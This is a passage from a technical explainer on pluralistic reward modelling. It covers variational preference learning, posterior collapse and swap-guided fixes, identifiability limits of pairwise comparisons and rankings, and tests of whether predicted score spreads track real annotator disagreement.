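Suppose half of all users always pick detailed answers and the other half always pick brief ones. Without a user vector, the best prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.69 per choice. If the encoder gives the two kinds of user means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 0.5, this loss falls to 0.01, but the penalty is 2.32 before it is multiplied by β. With one choice to predict and β at 1, the total is 2.33, which is worse than the 0.69 without a vector. With β at 0.1, the total is 0.24, so using the vector is better.

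Changing the means and deviations wouldn't let the vector lower the total loss at β = 1. When each penalty is weighed against a single new choice, information about the user can never reduce the first term by more than it increases the second. Poddar and colleagues used much smaller values of β for language models, 0.0001 on one dataset and 0 on the other.

### The language model version

In simulated control tasks, VPL's encoder is a small network that takes a fixed number of comparisons. The encoder for text is more complex. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the researchers compute once and store. A small network combines the two embeddings of each comparison. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each comparison, then merges the results into the mean and standard deviation of the user vector.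 This encoder can take a varying number of comparisons, and one dataset provides between two and eight. The user vector has 512 numbers when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama-2-7B.

To score a new response, VPL joins the response's embedding to the user vector and passes both through another small network. Training also adjusts the language model that produces this embedding, by changing only a small set of added parameters.

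The encoder reads a set of comparisons from one user, which Poddar and colleagues call the context. On larger datasets, they found it essential to show the encoder several contexts for each choice it had to help predict. They copied each training comparison four or eight times and gave every copy a different context from the same user. They drew these contexts from a pool of 100 labelled comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. This presumably teaches the encoder to rely on what a user's choices have in common, because an encoder that relied on one peculiar comparison would fail on most of the copies.

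These language experiments used simulated users. In the larger dataset, UltraFeedback-P, a user who cares about honesty always picks the response that GPT-4 rated as more honest. Real people's choices would be harder to compress into a vector.

### What the spread around one user means

The encoder's standard deviations describe the model's uncertainty about one user, not disagreement between users. More comparisons should reduce them if the comparisons are informative. A comparison on which everyone would make the same choice doesn't help the model distinguish one user from another.

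Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to decide what to ask. They look for the set of comparisons whose answers would reveal most about the vector, and in a control task this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) apply a model based on VPL to survey answers. They choose the question that would best help predict the person's other answers, since some parts of the vector may not matter for those answers. They stop when the best remaining question is expected to help only a small fraction as much as the first was.

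Lee and colleagues' model explicitly narrows the distribution as it gets more data. It infers a separate bell curve from each comparison and multiplies the curves together, so four comparisons that each give a standard deviation of 1 combine to give 0.5. But the combined width doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. Two with means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 1 give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the same standard deviation as two that agree. A user with contradictory tastes can therefore appear as well understood as a consistent one. VPL's encoder processes all the comparisons together, so it could at least learn to widen the distribution when they conflict.

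Some implementations ignore the uncertainty when they score responses. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the standard deviations to zero at evaluation, which makes the results repeatable but can make predictions overconfident. In the example where a detailed answer scores 3z points higher, suppose a user's z has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Using the mean alone gives an 82% chance that the user picks the detailed answer, while averaging over the possible values of z gives 67%.

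### Scores for a whole population

VPL can also produce a distribution of scores across all users. You draw many vectors from the prior and score the response with each one. Using the same vectors for every response preserves information about how scores vary together across responses, which separate distributions lose. Poddar and colleagues use draws from the prior to train robot controllers that can serve any user.

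The result describes the population only if the prior matches the distribution of real users' vectors. In the example with means of 2 and −2, almost no user has a vector between −0.5 and 0.5, but 38% of draws from a standard bell curve fall there. These draws would represent people who hardly care about detail, and the reward model would have had almost no training on such vectors.

On UltraFeedback-P, the penalty's weight was 0, so nothing in the loss tied the users' vectors to the prior. Drawing from the encoder's outputs for actual users would be safer than drawing from the prior. In the control experiments, the prior's means and widths were learned, which helps if all users are off-centre, but the prior still has only one peak. Lee and colleagues use an average of several learned bell curves, which can have a peak for each common kind of user.

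### Scores on different scales

Even with a matching prior, scores may not be comparable between users. Poddar and colleagues give an example in which one reward function scores two responses at 100 and 50, and another scores them at 50 and 0. Both functions predict the same choices. If half the draws give the first pair of scores and half give the second, the distribution for the better response has peaks at 100 and 50, so people seem to disagree about that response even though they would all make the same choices.

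This example shows a shift, since both functions leave a gap of 50. The size of the gap can also differ between users. If one group picks the brief answer 80% of the time, the best gap for its members is 1.39 points. If another group always picks the detailed answer, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap depends on when training stops and might be 6 points or 12. Averaging the scores would then give the consistent group much more influence, even if its members don't care more about the outcome.

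Dividing each user's scores by their average doesn't solve this. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would become 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, while 2, 1 and 0 would stay as they are. Poddar and colleagues tried this method in a navigation task and it failed badly.

Their preferred remedy replaces a response's score with the average chance that the user prefers it to the members of a comparison set. For three responses, each compared with the other two, this gives:

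| User | Scores of a, b and c | Average win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 102, 101, 100 | 0.81, 0.50, 0.19 |
| Second | 2, 1, 0 | 0.81, 0.50, 0.19 |
| Third | 20, 10, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 |

The first two users now have identical scores, and the third user's scores are no longer ten times as far apart. In the control tasks, the comparison set had 1,000 members. For a chatbot, the set would have to contain other responses to the same prompt, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts.

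The win probability is a Borda count for one user, so it too doesn't measure how much that user values a response. Averaging the win probabilities over all users gives the same ranking as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the spread around the average shows whether a response with a middling average is middling for everyone or liked by some users and disliked by others.

### Posterior collapse

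*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL's reward model often ignores the user vector, a problem called posterior collapse. The encoder then outputs nearly the same distribution for every user, and VPL becomes an ordinary reward model. Researchers had long known of the problem in other models trained with this kind of loss, but not in preference learning.

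The penalty favours collapse because it is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, whatever the user chose. The problem is worse when each user has made few choices. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied training in which each user's data stay on that user's device. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, they argue that with so little data the penalty outweighs the gain in prediction. In the example with detailed and brief answers, at β = 1, using the vector lowers the total loss from 5.55 to 2.38 when eight choices share one penalty, but raises it from 0.69 to 2.33 when there is only one choice.

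A strong reward model adds to the problem because it can predict many choices from the text alone. Poddar and colleagues' Pets dataset has two kinds of simulated user, who compare statements about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. They agree on every pairing except dogs and cats. A model without a user vector can therefore predict five of the six pairings perfectly and give even odds on the sixth, for an average loss of 0.12, so adding the vector could reduce the loss by at most 0.12.

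Yet Kim and Kim also saw collapse with β as low as 0.0000003. At that weight, giving all 1,024 numbers a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would add less than 0.001 to the loss, so the penalty is unlikely to have outweighed the benefit of a useful vector. They suggest instead that noisy choices between complicated texts are hard to compress, so the vectors are unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore them. Once it does, even a tiny penalty is enough to cause collapse. This fits their records of a collapsed run, in which the means and standard deviations varied at first and then drifted to 0 and 1.

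Changing the prior can reduce the penalty for a distinctive vector. Koo and colleagues build each user's prior from the distributions of other users, and Lee and colleagues use a prior made of several bell curves, which works similarly. If half of the prior's weight lies around 2 and half around −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty for a user at 2 is 0.69 instead of 2.32.

### The swap test

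Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons and running the encoder again. The swapped data represent a user with exactly opposite choices. If the encoder's output hardly changes, it contains no information about what the user prefers.

They ran the test on Pets with two language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the swap did not change the output, so VPL had collapsed. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two sets of means moved apart during training until one was roughly the negative of the other, while the standard deviations stayed about the same.

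Any two distinct vectors would allow different scores for users with opposite preferences. But the prior is centred on zero, so opposite vectors incur a smaller average penalty than other pairs the same distance apart. With standard deviations of 0.5, means of 2 and −2 have an average penalty of 2.32, while means of 4 and 0 average 4.32.

The Pets dataset also suits the test unusually well. In Poddar and colleagues' version, the encoder reads only comparisons between dogs and cats, so swapping a dog lover's choices produces a cat lover, and the dataset contains both. Swapping the choices of a user who values honesty produces someone who always prefers the less honest response, and few real populations would include such a person.

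### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim turn the mirror pattern into a training goal in Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). The first of its three parts is an extra loss for the encoder:

½ × (1 + cos(m, m′)) + 0.1 × ½ × (1 − cos(v, v′))

Here m is the list of means, v is the list of log variances, and m′ and v′ are the same lists after the swap. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore lowest when the swap reverses the direction of the means and leaves the direction of the log variances unchanged. The imaginary users affect only the encoder's training. SPL doesn't train the reward model to predict their choices, so the reward model doesn't have to learn scores for people who prefer dishonesty.

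The cosine ignores length, so means of 0.001 and −0.001 satisfy the first term as well as means of 2 and −2. The loss therefore can't by itself stop the means from shrinking towards zero. When Kim and Kim added only this loss to VPL, it prevented collapse with the smaller Llama model but not with the larger one.

The second part lets the distribution of a user's vector take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. SPL draws a vector from the encoder's normal distribution and then transforms it twice. Each step multiplies every number by a scale and adds a shift, and both can depend on the numbers earlier in the list. This general technique is called an inverse autoregressive flow. The encoder guides the steps with an additional output, c, which SPL splits with the help of the swapped output, c′:

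d = (c − c′) / 2 and e = (c + c′) / 2

If c is 5 and c′ is 1, then d is 2 and e is 3. Swapping the user's choices changes d to −2 and leaves e at 3. SPL uses d only for the shifts, which move the vector, and e only for the scales, which stretch or compress it. The shifts therefore depend on information that reverses with the user's choices, while the scales depend on information that stays the same, such as the topic of the comparisons.

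Kim and Kim prove that this split sets a tighter upper limit than an ordinary flow on how far the final vectors can depart from the mirror pattern, though the actual departure may not be smaller. The split version also predicted choices better in their experiments.

The third part changes how the reward model uses the vector. VPL appends the vector to the response's embedding. SPL uses it to calculate a multiplier and a shift for every number in the embedding, so one user's vector can amplify a feature of the text that another's suppresses. If the vector is uninformative, the reward model can learn to keep these adjustments nearly the same for everyone.

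In tests with the larger model, the other two parts couldn't prevent collapse without the flow, even together. Combining the flow with either one kept nearly all of the vector's numbers in use. Changing how the reward model uses the vector mattered more when the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels. Without that part, the vectors still varied between users, but predictions became considerably worse, so a vector that hasn't collapsed can still be a poor guide to what someone prefers.

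### Variational models without users

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses variational inference, the general method behind VPL's loss, but it infers two hidden quantities that don't describe the user: the weights of objectives such as safety and helpfulness, which depend on the prompt, and features such as coherence, which depend on the prompt and the response. VRM doesn't take a user's earlier choices as input, so it gives the same distribution of scores for a given prompt and response, whoever the user is. This makes it closer to ArmoRM, whose weights also depend on the prompt, than to VPL.

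## What can comparisons reveal about disagreement, and what can they not?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Finding two populations that produce the same data but differ in a quantity proves that the quantity isn't identifiable. Earlier sections gave mild examples of quantities that comparisons can't identify, such as the unit of a mean-variance model's scores and the distances between a categorical model's scores. Comparisons can also leave open which of two responses people value more on average.

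### Two worlds with the same data

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, a and b, and two equally large groups of people. Everyone values a at 0.

| | Value of b to one half | Value of b to the other half | Average value of b | Share preferring b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second world | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, b is better than a in the first world and worse in the second. But in both worlds half of people pick b, so even unlimited comparisons look the same. Any fixed procedure for turning the comparisons into scores therefore returns the same scores in both worlds and gets the order wrong in at least one.

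The proof assumes that people always pick the response they value more, so their choices contain no information about how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so the two worlds would give different results, with b winning 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second. But other pairs of worlds would still give the same results. Suppose 40% of people value b 4 points above a, and 60% value it 1.53 points below. The average gap is 0.68 in favour of b, yet b wins 50% of comparisons. If every gap is reversed, b still wins 50%, but the average now favours a. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the impossibility result to every choice rule in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the score gap.

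### What an even split can mean

Suppose annotators choose response a over response b half of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits this with equal scores, and a mean-variance model fits it with equal means, whatever the standard deviations. A mixture model can fit it with two groups of equal size, one that scores a higher by 3 points and one that scores b higher by 3 points. All three models have a loss of 0.69, so more comparisons of this pair would not help us choose between them.

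Many annotators may also have had no preference and picked one because they had to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study a model in which people would answer "a", "b" or "neither" if they could. It describes each pair of responses with three numbers:

- The average lean, μ, is the share who would answer "a" minus the share who would answer "b".
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their own average lean. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of each answer.
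- The undecided share, α, is the share of "neither" answers.

If undecided people toss a fair coin when they have to choose, anonymous choices determine μ. But τ and α can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, each of these populations produces a 75–25 split, with μ = 0.5:

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a three times in four | 0 | 0 |
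| 75% always pick a and 25% always pick b | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half always pick a and half are undecided | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and ask users for more information in the third. But no test based on anonymous choices can tell two of these populations apart, because it will be wrong at least half of the time for at least one of them. The coin toss is also a favourable assumption. If undecided people instead tend to pick whichever response they read first, the choices may not even determine μ.

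### What linked choices add

Suppose annotators compare a with b, and also c with d. Half of them prefer a and c, and the other half prefer b and d. Each pair splits evenly, so the choices look random if the data don't show who made them. Linking the two choices made by each person reveals the groups:

| One person's choices | Two opposed groups | Everyone guesses |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 50% | 25% |
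| a and d | 0% | 25% |
| b and c | 0% | 25% |
| b and d | 50% | 25% |

When two groups have opposite tastes, a person's first choice perfectly predicts their second. If people followed their group's taste only 80% of the time, their two choices would fit the same group 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MaxMin-RLHF, PAL and VPL all rely on such correlations between a person's choices. The correlations show that something about the annotator persists from one choice to the next, but it need not be a value. Someone who picks longer answers out of haste produces the same pattern as someone who wants more detail.

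A lack of correlation is harder to interpret. If people have firm tastes on both pairs, but their tastes on the two are unrelated, each combination of choices occurs 25% of the time, just as it does with guessing. Distinguishing these cases requires having the same people judge the same pair again.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that such repeats identify persistent disagreement:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person contradicts themselves)

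When people split evenly, two people disagree half of the time. If everyone has firm tastes, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 1. If everyone guesses, people contradict themselves half of the time and τ is 0. If people follow their taste 80% of the time, they contradict themselves 32% of the time and τ is 0.36. The earlier experiment with ten participants who repeated their judgments can't provide this estimate, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. The formula also assumes that people don't remember their first answer, since someone who guesses once and repeats the guess from memory appears to have a firm taste.

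Letting annotators answer "neither" reveals the undecided share, which repeats alone don't. In simulations, 512 anonymous choices per pair were little better than chance for deciding whether to average out noise, personalise or ask for more information. Adding repeats revealed persistent disagreement and adding a "neither" option revealed indecision, but only the two together reliably identified all three cases. The simulated people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so real annotators could be harder to classify.

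Choosing the right action could require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of choosing correctly for one pair, and both τ and α are at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds. The theoretical guarantee then requires about 61,000 single choices, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 with a "neither" option. The simulations succeeded with far fewer, at most 64 repeats per pair. But most real datasets have one choice per pair, so a reward model would have to estimate τ and α from similar pairs.

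*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes a way to do this without literal repeats. A model learns to predict the chance that one person makes two particular choices, using linked choices on different pairs. The researchers then give it the same pair twice. If p is a person's chance of picking a, the model's predictions provide the average of p² and the average of p × (1 − p). These add up to the average of p, so the variance of p between people is

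average of p² − (average of p)²

If two equal groups pick option a 80% and 20% of the time, the variance in the probability of picking it is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average score gap gives an approximate variance of the gap. The result here is 1.44, while the true variance is 1.92. The paper also proves that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous choices can reliably estimate this variance. The version that uses linked choices depends on the model extrapolating correctly from different pairs to repeated ones.

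### How many choices does each annotator need to make?

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of annotators' preferences and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The survey credits this result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper it cites is by Chidambaram and colleagues. That paper's theorems are more limited and depend on how many choices each annotator makes.

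Chidambaram and colleagues assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as relevance and style, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options. The weights differ between annotators, and they aim to recover the distribution of these weights.

| Choices by each annotator | Are the weights identifiable? |
|---|---|
| One choice between two responses | No |
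| One choice among three or more responses | Yes, under the conditions below |
| Many varied choices between two responses | Yes, separately for each annotator |

For the first row, suppose half of the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. The annotators then split evenly on every pair of responses, whatever the weights are, so we can't infer the weights from the data.

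The second row restates a 2012 theorem from economics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. Besides the linear reward and the choice rule, it requires:

- at least three options in each choice
- features that can vary freely in a region around zero
- no connection between annotators' tastes and the prompts and responses they receive
- a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails, which includes normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

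Annotators only have to name their favourite answer, not rank them all. Suppose three answers have detail scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the annotators give detail a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. Every pair of answers splits evenly, as it would if everyone guessed. But when people choose among all three, 44% pick the most detailed answer, 44% the least detailed and 12% the one in the middle, whereas guessing would give each answer 33%.

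The case in the third row requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are features. It also requires the probability of each choice, which a single pick doesn't provide. A linear head with 3,000 features, about the size of MiCRo's, would need 3,000 different comparisons from each person, many of them repeated. Still, this case shows that choices among three options aren't strictly necessary.

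In their abstract, Chidambaram and colleagues extend the negative result to any finite number of comparisons per annotator, but their proof covers only one comparison each. The example in the proof no longer works if each annotator judges the same pair twice. When the two groups' score gaps are 3 and −3, for instance, people repeat their choice 91% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

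Their experiment also shows that identifiable preferences can be hard to learn. They simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made a single choice among two or three phrases. For the opposed personalities, accuracy was 52% and 55% with two phrases, and 58% for both with three. Training with the true personality labels and plenty of data gave 76% and 77%. For the remaining personality, adding the third phrase lowered accuracy from 65% to 63%.

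### When a few groups are identifiable

Despite the negative result, anonymous comparisons can sometimes reveal groups. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider exactly two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. If there are at least five responses and the choice shares for every pair are known, these shares almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. The exceptions have probability zero if the scores and sizes are drawn at random from a continuous range. The groups' names and the zero point of each group's scores remain arbitrary.

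Counting unknowns helps to explain why five responses are needed:

| Responses to one prompt | Pairs to compare | Unknowns with two groups | Unknowns in a mean-variance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Each pair of responses provides one equation, and with two groups it takes five responses to get at least as many equations as unknowns. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so training a reward model on them requires assuming that tastes inferred from one prompt also apply to others.

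Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If all the means in a mean-variance model are equal, preferences split evenly on every pair, so comparisons can't determine the standard deviations, however many responses there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the general conditions under which DPL recovers the true distribution.

Two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes are one of the rare exceptions to the five-response theorem, so the two results are consistent. But such exact opposites are rare only if the population consists of a few groups. If tastes follow a bell curve, some of the people at any point on it can be paired with people who have exactly opposite tastes. Replacing these pairs with people who choose at random would leave every choice share unchanged. A developer can therefore identify two groups from anonymous comparisons only if they already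 know that there are two.

Rankings provide more information because they link several comparisons by one person. Someone who ranks four responses has made six comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings by choosing the top response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove several results about mixtures of k such models when each person ranks all m responses:

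- If m is at most 2k − 1, the mixture is not identifiable.
- Two groups are identifiable if there are at least four responses.
- With six or more responses, the mixture is identifiable apart from rare exceptions if k is at most the factorial of (m − 2) / 2, rounding the fraction down. This allows 2 groups for six responses, 6 for eight and 24 for ten.

Even full rankings of the same three responses therefore don't always identify two groups. The theorem about choices among three responses requires many different sets of responses with varying features. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study that used rankings of five candidates to divide Irish voters into four blocs. The study's model is not identifiable, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

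Complete rankings aren't always needed. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two groups are identifiable with four or more options if people rank their top three. Combining rankings of people's top two with comparisons of every pair is also enough.

### Groups are easier to identify than strength of feeling

Knowing who belongs to each group wouldn't distinguish the two worlds in the original example, because in both worlds one group always picks b and the other always picks a. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preference.

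*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how this works when one person from each of the two groups judges every pair. In the first world, under the Bradley-Terry model, both people pick b 26% of the time and both pick a 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², and dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives the correct average gap of 1. In the second world, the ratio is reversed and the average gap is −1. But a careful annotator with mild preferences may also choose consistently, and the method would then treat those preferences as strong.

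The undetermined constant in each group's scores affects MaxMin-RLHF and can also change which response looks best. Suppose one group scores a and b at 0 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and −2. Judging each response by its lowest score favours a, but if we add 10 to both of the second group's scores, it favours b. The average favours a either way. The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores always avoids this problem.

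Ratings could distinguish the two worlds, since b's average rating would be 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on squared error recovers expected utility if people report their true values. However, strict and lenient raters would appear to disagree even if they ranked every response the same way.

The table shows what each design can learn with unlimited data of the kind listed, and what remains an assumption.

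| Design | Data needed | What the data identify | What is only assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | Comparisons of each response with several others | Choice shares for each pair, and usually relative means and deviations if the assumptions hold | Bell curves, independent scores, and a common zero and unit across prompts |
| Categorical | Comparisons of each response with several others | Choice shares for each pair, but not always a unique distribution | Independent scores and the distances between them |
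| Quantile | Ratings for each attribute, plus comparisons to set the attributes' weights | The distribution of ratings among responses with the same features | A shared rating scale, and that low ratings on different attributes go together |
| Mixture | Several linked choices per annotator, or rankings | Each group's size and choice probabilities, if the groups differ enough | The number of groups, the choice rule, and how scores compare between groups |
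| Variational latent-user | Several linked choices from each of many users | How a user's choices predict that user's other choices | The prior's shape, the meaning of the vector's numbers, and how scores compare between users |

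## Do the predicted spreads match real disagreement between annotators?

Comparisons sometimes contain enough information to determine a response's spread, but a trained model may still predict it incorrectly. To check, researchers need data in which they know where people disagree. Some have planted a conflict in the training data, and others have used several people's judgments of the same responses. Reward models that predict score distributions detect planted conflicts well, but they detect real disagreement only moderately better than guessing.

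### Conflicts planted in the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on the artificial options described earlier, where a coin flip makes each option from 0.8 upwards worth either zero or twice its number. The mean and standard deviation of such an option's value therefore both equal its number. DPL correctly gave these options wide distributions, while an ordinary reward model gave them low scores that closely followed the Borda count. For example, option 0.9 has an average value of 0.9 but a Borda count of 0.5, the same as option 0.4.

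This task is easier than predicting disagreement about text because each option can be compared with many others, while in a typical preference dataset each response is compared only once.

The same researchers then trained DPL on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. They compared the resulting r² values, which are low when much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context.

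| Training data | r², mean-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both kinds of label, the mean-variance model attributed 47% of the variation to hidden context, compared with 11% and 23% for the separate datasets.

The researchers built this conflict into the data by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of it by the opposite standard. The fall in r² shows that DPL can detect two contradictory labelling rules when each applies to a large part of the data. Disagreement between real annotators may be much less systematic. Even when GPT-3.5 applied the annotators' standard, it matched their labels only 63% of the time, so some of the learned spread could come from this mismatch.

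No particular value of r² marks a dataset as contested. The categorical model's value for harmlessness alone is the same as the mean-variance model's value for the mixed data, perhaps because the entropy bonus widens the categorical distributions. Since r² describes a whole dataset, it also can't show whether the responses with wide distributions are the ones annotators disagree about. The paper includes one encouraging example, a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-variance model assigned a higher mean and a wider spread to the answer that complied than to the refusal.

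Sun and colleagues instead added random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of the training data, then measured PURM's average uncertainty. The uncertainty rose until about half of the comparisons were reversed, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority. Two methods that use groups of models didn't show this pattern.

However, a model could pass this test without learning any spread, because PURM measures uncertainty by how much score distributions overlap. Suppose everyone originally agrees about a pair, and we give a Bradley-Terry model's scores a fixed standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the labels are reversed, the gap between the scores that best fits the labels is 2.20, and the overlap is 0.55. At 30%, the gap is 0.85 and the overlap is 0.91, and at 50%, the gap is 0 and the overlap is 1. The overlap rises and falls as it did in the experiment, even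 though only the means change.

PURM's uncertainty was also higher for unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than for ordinary chat. A high value can therefore mean either inconsistent labels or a lack of similar text in the training data.

### What real annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between people in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets on which they trained their revised mean-variance model:

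| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators' task | Compare the two responses | Rate each response from 1 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Weighted kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

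The amount of disagreement depends on how it is defined and what annotators are asked to judge. *Diffusion Reward Models* counts even slight preferences on opposite sides, and finds opposing choices in 46% of MultiPref pairs. But when the annotators judged harmlessness separately, they agreed completely on 87% of pairs. Differences in expertise may also contribute. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four annotators for each MultiPref pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers.

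To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
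| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses. If one answer is long and the other short, length will look like the cause even if an annotator chose at random. Only repeated judgments by the same people could rule out random choice. The table does show that the responses in most diverging pairs differ in ways that people could reasonably disagree about.

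### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the diverging pairs. They trained models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs. They measured performance with AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random diverging pair above a random pair on which annotators agreed.

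The detectors differ between designs. For single-score models, a small gap between the two scores counts as a sign of disagreement. For mean-variance models, the sign is a low value of

|m(a) − m(b)| − λ × (s(a) + s(b))

where the researchers chose the weight λ using another 500 examples. For the categorical model, it is a high product of the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, as before.

| Model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
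|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, single score | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters, single score | 0.40 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Squared-error regression, majority labels | – | 0.49 |
| Squared-error regression, all labels | – | 0.48 |
| Mean-variance, original DPL loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean-variance, revised loss | 0.62 | 0.58 |
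| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | 0.65 |

Even the best of these results is a weak signal. Suppose 24% of pairs diverge, and the detector's values follow two bell curves of equal width, one for diverging pairs and one for the rest. With an AUROC of 0.65, if a developer flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest values, about 44% of them would diverge, compared with 24% in a random sample. The flagged pairs would include only 18% of all diverging pairs.

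The mean-variance results also don't measure the spread alone, because the detector includes the gap between the means. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.3, and another has a gap of 2 and standard deviations of 1. With λ at 0.5, the detector gives −0.1 and 1, so it ranks the first pair as more contested despite its narrow spreads. With λ at 1.5, it gives −0.7 and −1, so it ranks the second pair as more contested.

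The single-score results below 0.5 mean that diverging pairs in MultiPref tended to have larger score gaps than the pairs they were compared with. One possible reason is that very similar responses get similar scores, and annotators agree that they are about equal. If we treated a large gap as the sign of disagreement instead, Nemotron's AUROC would become 0.60, close to the revised mean-variance model's 0.62. The AUROC of the Bradley-Terry model trained on all labels would become 0.56, slightly above the original DPL model's 0.55. So on MultiPref, models that predict no spread could have detected disagreement about as well. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule gives 0.52 at most, so the distributions seem to add more there.

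With 500 test pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, depending on how many pairs count as diverging. The difference between 0.57 and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 is therefore negligible.

No detector could reach an AUROC of 1, either, because a few votes are a noisy measure of disagreement. If each annotator has an 80% chance of preferring the first response, four annotators will all agree only 41% of the time. Suppose half of all pairs have an underlying split of 95–5 and half have one of 70–30, and any pair without a unanimous vote counts as diverging. A detector that knew every underlying split would have an AUROC of 0.78, which is still well above the results in the table.

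Zhang and colleagues also applied the categorical model to WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots. For each prompt, they averaged the model's predicted divisiveness over answers from five language models, then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of them, some language models complied and others refused, and 8 were open to several readings. These are plausible causes of disagreement, but we would need the same counts for ordinary prompts to know how much the ranking helped find such cases.

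### When the spread follows the mean

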